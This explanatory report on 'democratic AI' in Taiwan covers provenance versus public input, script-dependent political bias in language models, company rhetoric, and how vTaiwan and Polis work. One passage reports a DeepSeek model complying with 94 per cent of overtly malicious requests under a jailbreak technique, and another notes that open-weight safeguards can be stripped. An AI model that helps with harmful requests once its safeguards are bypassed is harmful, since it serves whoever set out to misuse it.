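# Democratic provenance and democratic input in AI: the case of Taiwan

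## Taiwan's dispute with China, its digital institutions and how language models are made

"Democratic AI" has two common meanings. In one, an AI system is democratic because people in a democracy built it, wrote the text it learned from or made the chips it runs on. In the other, it is democratic because the people it affects helped decide how it should behave or what rules should bind it. Taiwan, an island democracy of 23 million people, pursues both against the background of a dispute over whether it is a country. Its government has held public deliberations on AI since 2023. That year it also began funding TAIDE, a family of language models, partly so that Taiwanese users would not have to depend on models that learned from text written in China. Factories in Taiwan also make most of the world's advanced chips.

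### Taiwan's political position

Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China (ROC). Revolutionaries founded the republic on the Chinese mainland in 1912, and it took control of Taiwan from Japan in 1945. In 1949 it lost a civil war to the Communist Party, which set up the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept the island under martial law until 1987. Voters elected the legislature directly for the first time in 1992 and the president in 1996. Since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

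The PRC has never governed Taiwan, but it claims the island as its territory and refuses to rule out taking it by force. In his National Day speech in October 2026, Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said, "We are open to exchanges, but will not accept subordination." *Lai's 'Double Ten' speech rebuked for stoking cross-Straits confrontation*, by Deng and Guo (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a spokesperson for China's defence ministry replied that there is only one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The United Nations switched recognition to the PRC in 1971, and the United States did so in 1979. Only 12 states still recognise the government in Taipei, according to *Status of Taiwan (ROC) in an era of growing tension*, a European Parliament briefing by Jochheim (2026).

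The dispute affects even simple factual questions. Taiwan's National Day is 10 October and the PRC's is 1 October. Taiwan has its own president, and its people write Chinese in Traditional characters, while mainlanders use Simplified ones. A Taiwanese user who asks a chatbot when "our national day" is, or who leads "our country", expects a different answer than a user in Beijing would.

Taiwan's parties disagree about China too. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) treats Taiwan as a sovereign country. The KMT favours engagement with Beijing and stays open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. In the 2024 election the KMT won 52 of the legislature's 113 seats, the DPP 51 and the smaller Taiwan People's Party 8. The KMT and the Taiwan People's Party have often voted together since then, so the president's opponents control the legislature.

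### From the Sunflower Movement to a digital ministry

On 18 March 2014 several hundred young activists, most of them students, occupied the legislature. They opposed a trade pact with Beijing and the secretive way the KMT, then in government, was pushing it through. The occupation, which became known as the Sunflower Movement, ended about three weeks later, after the speaker accepted the demand for a review procedure before any vote on the pact.

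The protesters had help from g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and other citizens that began in 2012. Its members copied data from government websites, whose addresses end in gov.tw, and published clearer versions at g0v.tw. During the occupation, hundreds of them broadcast and documented what happened in the chamber, according to *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a Plurality chapter that the programmer Audrey Tang co-wrote.

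Public trust in the government was low after the occupation. Tang (2019), in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, cites a poll from that time in which 76 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the government. That December Jaclyn Tsai, the minister responsible for digital technology, went to a g0v hackathon and proposed a neutral platform where online communities could discuss policy. In 2015 g0v volunteers responded with vTaiwan, a process that combines online opinion collection with meetings of the people a policy affects.

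Tang's career followed the same path. The cabinet first took Tang on as a "reverse mentor", a young outsider who advises a minister. Tang became minister without portfolio under President Tsai Ing-wen in October 2016. OCAC News, a Taiwanese government news service, also reports that date. In August 2022 Tang became the first head of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). The sequence of events is well established, but the explanation that g0v's conduct in 2014 convinced the government of the value of its methods comes mainly from Tang and Tang's co-authors, who had a stake in the story.

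Thian's *‘Turning conflicts into co-creation’*, reporting on a 2023 talk by Tang, says that MODA also grew partly out of a rapid-response team that several ministries formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same talk, Tang called MODA one of very few ministries to combine democratic participation with digital policy and cyber security. But its founding statute (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2022) does not include public participation among the ministry's ten tasks. The list covers telecommunications, digital industries, cyber security, government data and international cooperation, and ends with a catch-all for other digital matters. MODA was free to hold deliberations on AI, but the statute does not oblige any minister to continue them.

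### Which body does what

Five institutions recur in Taiwan's AI policy. The Executive Yuan is the cabinet, led by a premier whom the president appoints. It drafts most of the important bills, including the AI Basic Act, the framework law on AI that took effect in January 2026. The Legislative Yuan is the parliament, and it can rewrite or block the cabinet's bills. It also controls spending, and in May 2026 it approved a much smaller version of President Lai's special defence budget.

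The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is under the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, and has two agencies, one for digital industries and one for cyber security. It organised the public deliberations on AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-profit. *Alignment Assemblies*, MODA's web page on the programme, presents the results as information for policymakers and developers. The Executive Yuan was drafting the AI law at the time, so MODA could collect the public's views but could not by itself turn them into law.

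The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the cabinet's body for research policy. The legislature created it in its present form by restructuring the old science ministry in December 2021, on the same day that it approved MODA, according to *Organization Act for Ministry of Digital Development Cleared Legislative Floor in Taiwan*, a newsletter from the law firm Lee and Li. The NSTC started TAIDE and is now the lead authority under the AI Basic Act. So public deliberation on AI and public funding for a language model began in different parts of the government.

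Academia Sinica, the national academy, reports to the president rather than the cabinet, but as Tang has explained, the president has no control over the direction of its research. This independence made it acceptable as neutral ground, and g0v has held its hackathons there for more than ten years. Some of its researchers also build language models, and one of their experiments became the standard Taiwanese example of what can go wrong with such models.

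### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first split text into tokens, which are often a single Chinese character or part of an English word. They measure the size of a training collection in tokens, and the largest now hold trillions.

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01.

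Under this rule, a model's predictions reflect how often each continuation appears in similar passages of its training text, which matters a good deal for Taiwan. Suppose "our national day is" occurs a thousand times in that text, followed by 1 October 800 times and 10 October 200 times. If nothing else in the passages distinguishes the two cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives the dates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The model has no separate store of facts about who "we" are. If a feature such as a place name or the script does distinguish the cases, the loss is lowest when the model uses that feature and changes its prediction accordingly.

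Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To teach it more about a language or a subject, developers can continue the same training on new text. This step, called continued pretraining, costs far less than training a model from scratch. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples that pair a request with a good answer. Many developers add a further round in which people or other models rate its answers.

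Some companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the finished weights so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. They usually keep the training text private, so a team that adapts the model inherits the effects of text it cannot inspect. Most smaller developers accept this because they cannot afford to pretrain their own models.

In 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica converted Simplified Chinese data, including a mainland collection, to Traditional characters and used it to tune Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. When the academy put a test version online, users who asked about "our country" got answers that applied to the PRC. The academy soon withdrew it. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), the academy explained that a small team with limited funding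 had built the chatbot, and blamed inadequate and biased data. Having Taiwanese developers and an American base model did not prevent the tuning data from affecting the answers.

### Traditional and Simplified Chinese

Traditional characters are the older forms, and people use them in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Simplified characters have fewer strokes and are standard in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia. Most characters correspond one to one, so software can convert a text instantly. For example, the word for "brand" is 商标 in Simplified and 商標 in Traditional script, with the same pronunciation and meaning.

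Mainland China and Taiwan also use different words for some things. A computer mouse is a *shubiao* (鼠标) on the mainland and a *huashu* (滑鼠) in Taiwan. Converting the mainland word to traditional characters gives 鼠標, which a Taiwanese reader can make out but would not normally write. *TMMLU+* (2024), a test of models' knowledge in Traditional Chinese, gives computer memory as another example, which is 内存 on the mainland and 記憶體 in Taiwan. Some words are shared but differ in meaning, such as *tongzhi* (同志), which means "comrade" in the language of the Communist Party and ordinarily means a gay person in Taiwan.

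In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 110 terms that differ between mainland China and Taiwan. They gave each model the definitions in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese and asked for the matching word. Every model except Breeze, which was built for Traditional Chinese, was right significantly more often in Simplified. All 11 models also gave the other side's word more often when asked in Traditional than in Simplified, counting mainland words written in Traditional characters. Lyu and colleagues suspect that sparse training text for some Taiwanese terms is part of the cause.

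Converting a text from Simplified to Traditional characters also leaves its viewpoint unchanged. A news report that refers to "the Taiwan authorities", Beijing's usual term for a government it does not recognise, still does so after conversion. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) looked for such vocabulary in 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection of web text for training models. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and also teaches at National Taiwan University. Among the documents that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5 per cent of the Simplified ones contained a phrase typical of the PRC's framing, against 3.9 per cent of the Traditional ones. Phrases that treat Taiwan as a state, such as the names of its parliament and cabinet, appeared in 4.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 11.4 per cent of the Traditional ones. More than four fifths of the documents contained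 neither kind of phrase, so the figures show differences in political vocabulary but do not measure how widely each opinion is held.

Script is therefore a clue to viewpoint, and a model that learns to predict text can learn this association. Ko tested this on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA. Ko wrote statements in Traditional Chinese, converted only the characters to Simplified, and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". For "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the probability was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional and 0.03 in English. Matching statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no difference between the scripts, which rules out a general weakness in Simplified Chinese.

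The effect is less clear than the single statement suggests. In Traditional characters, the model also rejected the opposite claim, that Taiwan is not part of the PRC, with a "yes" probability of 0.12. Ko scored 16 pairs of opposing statements by subtracting the model's probability of agreeing with the PRC's side from its probability of agreeing with Taiwan's, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.58 in Traditional Chinese and +0.05 in Simplified, so in Simplified characters the model leaned to neither side on average. The cause is also uncertain, because FineWeb-2 is not NVIDIA's training set and NVIDIA lists data generated with Chinese companies' models among the material for the later stages of training.

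Differences between whole languages are harder to interpret. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and in English, and reports that 15 were inconsistent. That count looks too high, since the paper gives at least four models identical scores in both languages. The Chinese model DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese questions drew out Beijing's view. Ko suspects deliberate propaganda for foreign readers, but the Traditional characters in the Chinese questions may have drawn the model towards Taiwanese text.

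In a talk archived on SayIt, Tang described the Taiwanese government's insistence that models it sponsors avoid Beijing's standard in vocabulary and "ideology" as well as in characters. Vocabulary is easier to specify than ideology, because Taiwanese people agree on the word for a computer mouse but not on how to describe their state. A 1999 DPP resolution holds that Taiwan is a sovereign country whose present name is the Republic of China. On a constitutional reading, the Republic of China is the state and Taiwan is the area it now governs. The choice of name also affects how models respond. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the Simplified statement about belonging to the PRC, the probability of a "yes" fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

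## Democratic provenance and democratic input as two different claims

A claim of democratic provenance is that an AI system is democratic because of where its makers, training text, base model or chips come from. A claim of democratic input is that a system, or the law that governs it, is democratic because the affected public helped decide how the system should behave. One can check provenance by tracing the system's components, but checking input requires examining how people made the decisions and whether a different answer from the public could have changed the result. If it could not, the organisers consulted the public without letting it help decide.

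Neither claim implies the other. A company in California can train a model on American text and let a dozen employees choose how it answers political questions. Residents of Taipei could deliberate on the rules for a chatbot, and a developer could then apply those rules to a model from Beijing. Public input is possible even under authoritarian governments. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) notes that representative deliberation, in which organisers choose participants by lot so that the group mirrors the population, has gained footholds there too.

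### The parts of each claim

Provenance has four parts, which matter for different reasons. The developer's country determines which government can regulate the developer or give it orders. The training text and the base model shape the model's answers. The chips affect who can train a large model and which governments can cut off the supply, but they have almost no effect on the finished model's answers.

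The parts of an AI model often come from different countries. The chatbot that Academia Sinica withdrew in 2023 was developed in Taiwan from an American base model and tuned on data from mainland China. The essay *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites US government and media reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that the US bans from sale to China. Anyone who calls a model democratic by origin therefore has to say which part they mean.

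Forms of democratic input differ in what the public decides. The public can help set the agenda, meaning the questions that a deliberation or a government takes up. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Audrey Tang describes a 2023 online forum, linked to the American company OpenAI, whose agenda 1,000 American survey participants helped to set. The public can also choose a model's values, such as how it weighs honesty against avoiding harm.

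Deployment covers where organisations may use a model and when they must change or withdraw it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that research on democratic AI neglects this stage, even though a democratic government's legitimacy depends partly on citizens' power to revoke their consent. It proposes a way for users to raise problems collectively after release. Finally, the law binds every developer in a country, and the public usually decides on it through elected representatives.

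The definition also doesn't specify who the affected public is, a question political theorists call the boundary problem. A model sold worldwide affects people in almost every country, so democratic input from 1,000 Americans would still leave out Taiwanese users.

### The scholarly dispute over "democratising AI"

Seger and colleagues found that people at AI companies use "democratising AI" to mean four different things: letting more people use AI, helping more people build it, sharing its profits, and democratising its governance. Democratising governance means giving the people affected by AI influence over decisions about its use, development and profits.

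Seger and colleagues argue that use, development and profits are all matters of access, and that access has no moral value by itself. A tool for discovering drugs would help a fairly small group of researchers, but anyone could use it to find new poisons. If the public decided through a fair process to restrict the tool, restriction would be the democratic choice. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, make the same point with the example of a 1950s laboratory kit that let children handle uranium. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) accordingly advises researchers to write "access" when they mean access.

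None of the four meanings concerns a model's country of origin, though development comes closest. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing its image model by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. That is a good argument for having Vietnamese developers, and equally for having Taiwanese ones. But a developer in Taipei can ignore the Taiwanese public as easily as a developer in London can.

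Democratising governance has its critics too. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- The call for participation does not answer any demand for legitimation.
- It overlaps with existing governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
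- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In this report's terms, that means favouring input through the law and its administration over having the public choose a model's values directly.

The overlap is real where a law already covers the decision, but it is much less clear for a model's values. A law that makes developers publish their safety tests does not specify how a chatbot should describe Taiwan, and the company's staff decide what the law does not cover. The worry about resources is harder to dismiss, since people with free time are more likely to turn up. Seger and colleagues concede that volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for the public, so they prefer selection by lot.

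In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries instead that a majority could write its own opinions into a model that everyone uses. Masley points to polling in which more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and is glad that the main models do not reflect that view. In Taiwan, a simple vote on how a model should describe the country's status would have the same defect, because one camp would lose. But voting is only one form of input. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) insist that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. A deliberation could instead conclude that a model should explain the competing positions.

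*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls public control of large models illusory because they take so much effort and energy to build, and likens them to nuclear power, which only powerful institutions can run. The comparison partly undermines this conclusion, because elected governments license reactors even though voters do not operate them, and Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors.

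Recent work has mostly looked for a middle position. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting affected people set a model's values with deferring to experts on ethics. It suggests that neither may be enough alone, and favours combining the two with safeguards against monopoly.

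### What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by "democratic"

When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres, it said it wanted to "spread democratic AI". It defined this as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles", such as users' freedom to choose how they direct AI, limits on government control and a free market. Read literally, the definition is about the principles a system follows, regardless of who built it or who chose them, so it makes neither a provenance claim nor an input claim. OpenAI then turns to provenance in the same announcement, promising "continued US-led AI leadership", but mentions input only as something it hopes to work on in future.

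Other OpenAI documents refer more plainly to provenance. In a security paper for the programme, OpenAI says it wants a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) argues for building infrastructure partly so that the world's AI will be "based on American rather than PRC technology". *Open weights and AI for all*, which offers downloadable models to other governments, uses the phrase "US-led rails". There the claim is about the base model, since a government that adapts the weights still starts from an American one.

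OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also made the input claim. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company must ensure a future in which "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", and not by AI laboratories alone. He did not say which decisions or processes he meant. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* questions how this would work while AI laboratories spend millions on lobbying through Super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums.

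Anthropic's documents of 2026 are mostly about democracies as countries. The company's *2028* essay says democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", which is a claim about the maker's country. It calls for tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a coalition of democracies that would build AI "according to their common values" and share chips among its members. Anthropic's *Policy* page adds an input claim, the goal of giving more people around the world a say in how AI develops. Its examples are an EU code of practice, a certification standard and an industry forum, which give a say mainly to governments and organisations.

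### The argument from provenance to legitimacy

Much of this language relies on an argument that its users seldom set out in full:

1. Democracies hold AI developers to account.
2. Accountable developers build models that respect citizens.
3. Therefore, models from democracies are democratic.

Anthropic comes close to stating both premises on its policy page. It argues that "there are checks on how powerful technology gets used" where governments answer to their people, and that without that accountability AI could become a tool of surveillance and repression.

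The objection to premise 1 is that a democracy may have the power to control its AI companies without using it. Zimmermann's *How to really democratize AI* finds it implausible that firms are "aligned with democratic values" merely because they operate in a democracy, when they keep the real decisions to themselves. Accountability also tends to stop at the border. A customer in Taipei has no vote in US elections, but a US government order can cut off their access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

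The best reply compares democracies with dictatorships. American legislators, courts and journalists can expose a company's conduct or force it to change, and Anthropic cites transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. China has no competitively elected legislature or free press to do the same to DeepSeek. This comparison supports a weaker premise, that democracies hold developers more accountable than dictatorships do, mainly to their own citizens and on matters their laws cover.

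One objection to premise 2 is that a developer can obey every law and still build something that harms citizens, because the law has gaps. Amodei describes one in the United States, where the authorities can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes that analysis far more revealing. Developers in democracies also sell to undemocratic governments. OpenAI's first international partner was the United Arab Emirates, and The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* reports that executives on the project described building Arabic data sets without "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. Ko also found that an American model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, can agree with Beijing's claim to Taiwan when the claim is written in Simplified characters.

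Defenders can reply that developers in democracies behave better on average. Anthropic cites a US government test in which R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from 2025, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for defeating safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The gap is large, but the test measures whether a model refuses to help with harm, and a model could refuse all such requests and still misdescribe its user's country.

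Even if both premises hold, they show only that models from democracies respect citizens. The conclusion also requires assuming that respecting people amounts to letting them govern. But a kind monarch can respect subjects who have no vote. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as acceptance that the process behind a decision was "fair and well-considered", and a model's good behaviour does not show that anyone followed such a process.

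A defender could answer, in the spirit of Himmelreich, that citizens do govern AI when they elect the people who regulate it. This is a good answer, but it relies on democratic input through the law rather than on provenance. It also covers only the people who can vote on that law. Ryan (2026) makes this point against Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing that people who must comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them.

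### Three hard cases

Suppose an American company builds a model on an American base model without consulting the public. Its chips probably come from the United States and its allies. Its training text is harder to classify, because large web collections include text from mainland China. So the provenance claim holds for the maker, the base model and probably the chips, but is uncertain for the training text. The input claim fails for the agenda, the model's values and its deployment. American voters have had some indirect input through the law, but Taiwanese users have had none, except where Taiwan's own law binds the company.

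A Chinese open-weight model retrained in Taipei is harder to classify. Its last developer is Taiwanese and the new training text may be too, but the base model is Chinese. Retraining can change the model's behaviour a good deal. Anthropic warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the same openness lets a team in Taipei try to train out Beijing's restrictions. The base remains Chinese however much new text is added, so an accurate description gives the origin of each part separately. If Taiwanese citizens chose the values for the retraining, the model would have democratic input on its values despite its Chinese base. It could then deserve the word "democratic" more than the American model does, at least for users in Taiwan, though it might still be less safe to use.

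In another case, Taiwanese developers build a model and officials set its values. This is close to the policy Tang described of keeping Beijing's vocabulary and ideology out of government-sponsored models. The officials serve an elected government, which voters can remove at the next election. On Himmelreich's view, this may be democratic enough, provided the agency is open and answers to the legislature. But an election settles hundreds of questions at once, and hardly anyone bases their vote on how a chatbot should behave. The model has Taiwanese provenance, but the public has at most indirect input on its values, through the state.

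A consultation would change that verdict only if its results could change the model. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) held two deliberative workshops on AI in 2023. Its *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* reports Tang's statement that the discussions would help to "adjust the language model". That was a promise of input on a model's values, and the developers could keep it only by training the model differently because of what the participants said.

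## How vTaiwan and Polis turn opinions into proposals

Eight years before Taiwan's first public deliberations on AI, g0v volunteers built vTaiwan to settle disputes over digital law. vTaiwan has a much longer record than the AI deliberations, so it offers better evidence of whether public input can change what the government does.

### The four stages

In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, vTaiwan contributor Peter Cui names the four stages of the vTaiwan process as proposal, opinion collection, deliberation and realisation. *CrowdLaw for Congress* (2021), a set of case studies from the Governance Lab at New York University, describes who acts at each stage.

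Anyone can propose a topic at vTaiwan's weekly meetings. It goes forward only if the relevant government agency agrees to take responsibility for it and a facilitator takes charge. Volunteers then look for the people the issue affects.

**Opinion collection.** Staff of the Science and Technology Law Institute, a government-sponsored non-profit, organise the agency's drafts so that the public can discuss them. Volunteers send questionnaires to the people they have found and ask them to suggest other people. Anyone can then comment online for at least a month, and agencies must answer questions on the discussion forum within seven days. Volunteers often use the voting software Polis at this stage and publish a report on the results.

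**Deliberation.** The agency and the volunteers decide together whether to hold a meeting or collect more opinions. If they hold a meeting, they invite officials, scholars, companies and the most active online participants. Everyone else can watch a live stream and post in its chat, and the facilitator brings some of those posts into the discussion.

**Realisation.** The agency is responsible for acting on the "rough consensus", meaning broad agreement short of unanimity. It may draft a bill, which the Legislative Yuan must still pass. It may instead issue a guideline or statement, often explaining point by point why it is not proposing a law.

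The government therefore controls the start and end of the process, because an agency can refuse a topic or reject the final proposals. Volunteers run the steps in between, although the government provides funding. The *vTaiwan* page from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says that a government unit runs the process, but vTaiwan's own volunteers and most outside accounts disagree.

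### How Polis groups people by their votes

A Polis organiser posts a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to other people's statements, but they can add short ones of their own, including alternatives to those they dislike. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Tang said that trolls have much less reason to troll when no one can reply.

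In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the calculations behind the software, which several of them helped to build. The calculations use only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so the software worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes.

The software first puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

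A table of votes on 100 statements places each participant at a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to picture. Polis reduces these to two with a standard method called principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. For example, if people who think Uber is unsafe also tend to think it competes unfairly, a single axis can represent both opinions. Polis then plots everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together.

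Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have voted on few statements towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 out of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

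A second standard method, k-means, divides the map into groups. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every *k* from two to five and keeps the one that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups, but it never tests whether everyone belongs in a single group.

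Later versions of Polis also show a statement more often if it is new, if many people support it and few pass on it, or if it helps to place people on the map.

### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement. The estimate is (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), where passes count as votes. The added numbers set it at one half when nobody has voted, and stop the first few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The group-informed consensus score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

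score = ∏ (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

Suppose Polis has found one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Y | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

Statement X would win a simple vote, but Polis ranks statement Y higher because about two thirds of each group support Y, while only one fifth of the smaller group supports X. Small and colleagues say the score helps protect against the tyranny of the majority.

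The score gives the group of 20 as much weight as the group of 80. This protects a minority, but it also lets a small group push a popular statement far down the list. Support of 65 per cent in every group gives a score of about 0.42 with two groups but 0.18 with four, so scores from different deliberations are not comparable. The score is also unreliable when few people have voted. A statement with only one vote in each of two groups, both in favour, scores 0.44 and would rank above Y.

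### The Uber deliberation

The ride-hailing company Uber had operated in Taiwan since 2013. Its UberX drivers did not need a professional licence, and taxi drivers complained that they were losing income. Tang has said that vTaiwan's existing process did not work for this dispute, because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing. vTaiwan used Polis for the first time in the Uber debate.

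In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng used daily records to reconstruct the debate over whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. A moderator posted the opening statements on 30 June 2015, and official voting ran from 15 July to 14 August. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. *CrowdLaw for Congress* gives lower figures of 925 voters and 31,115 votes. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. Moderators removed about half the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

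Polis found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day onwards, one broadly for Uber and the other broadly against. Many statements had support in both groups. For example, people on each side wanted passengers to have insurance cover and thought the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxis as well.

The organisers had already suggested much of what participants agreed on. According to the daily records, the moderator's ten opening statements included calls for Uber to pay tax where it operates, for its cars to be clearly marked and for its drivers to have insurance. Tang later summed up the consensus as three requirements: Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. Participants could have voted the opening statements down, and they added detail of their own. MIT Technology Review reports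 that the two camps found this common ground themselves, by posting statements on safety and insurance that would win votes from the other side.

The statements then set the agenda for a two-hour meeting, which 1,875 people joined online. Uber, two taxi organisations and three ministries agreed to a plan, according to *CrowdLaw for Congress*, and the transport ministry promised to change its rules to match. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. App-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut ordinary fares, and their apps would have to show the driver's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings.

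This did not settle the dispute with Uber. The transport ministry was also fighting the company in court. The ministry lost in November 2015, but a higher court reversed the ruling in February 2016, according to *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), an article from the American foreign policy institute FPRI. A year after the vote, the government was considering expelling the company, Toh reported in *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market* (2016). The online magazine Shareable reported that fines for Uber drivers were rising even as the rules for taxis loosened.

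According to Tang, Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut the meter. The same law lets taxis charge more when demand is high, and lets carers in rural areas form cooperatives to drive passengers for pay. The outcome is close to what participants supported in 2015. But courts and fines also put pressure on Uber, so the deliberation explains the content of the new rules better than it explains why Uber obeyed them.

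### How often vTaiwan led to action

Estimates of vTaiwan's success vary widely. Tang has spoken of half a dozen laws and regulations, and Cui of more than 20 legislative reviews. In 2018 vTaiwan's website reported 26 cases, 80 per cent of which had led to "decisive government action". By December 2023, vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* reported more than 28 cases and the same percentage.

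These figures are compatible because they count different things. Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21, which fits Cui's number, and a review does not have to end in a new law. But other writers have used the figures to make stronger claims. *CrowdLaw for Congress* took the 80 per cent from a vTaiwan slide deck, and its summary describes the 26 cases as 26 pieces of national legislation. Beth Noveck, the Governance Lab's director, repeats that number in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, states that the government has "executed" over 80 per cent of vTaiwan's proposals. None of these sources lists the cases that count as action.

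The reported number of participants has grown in the same way. Noveck writes that more than 200,000 people helped craft the legislation. Participedia gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list, and reports between 350 and 2,300 participants in individual Polis discussions.

The vTaiwan debate on online alcohol sales produced a draft bill but no law, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether drafting a bill is decisive action. Merchants, shopping sites and child protection groups had been deadlocked for about four years. In March 2016 some 450 people discussed the issue on vTaiwan, and within weeks they recommended that buyers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put this into a draft bill by late April. After President Tsai took office that year, the new government withdrew all pending bills, including this one, and it never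 became law.

Other cases did end in legislation. *vtaiwan*, a page by the British innovation foundation Nesta, credits the process with a law on closely held companies, which have few shareholders. vTaiwan also contributed to an act that lets financial technology firms run small experiments outside the normal rules, though the organisers skipped the deliberation stage in that case because of pressure to legislate quickly.

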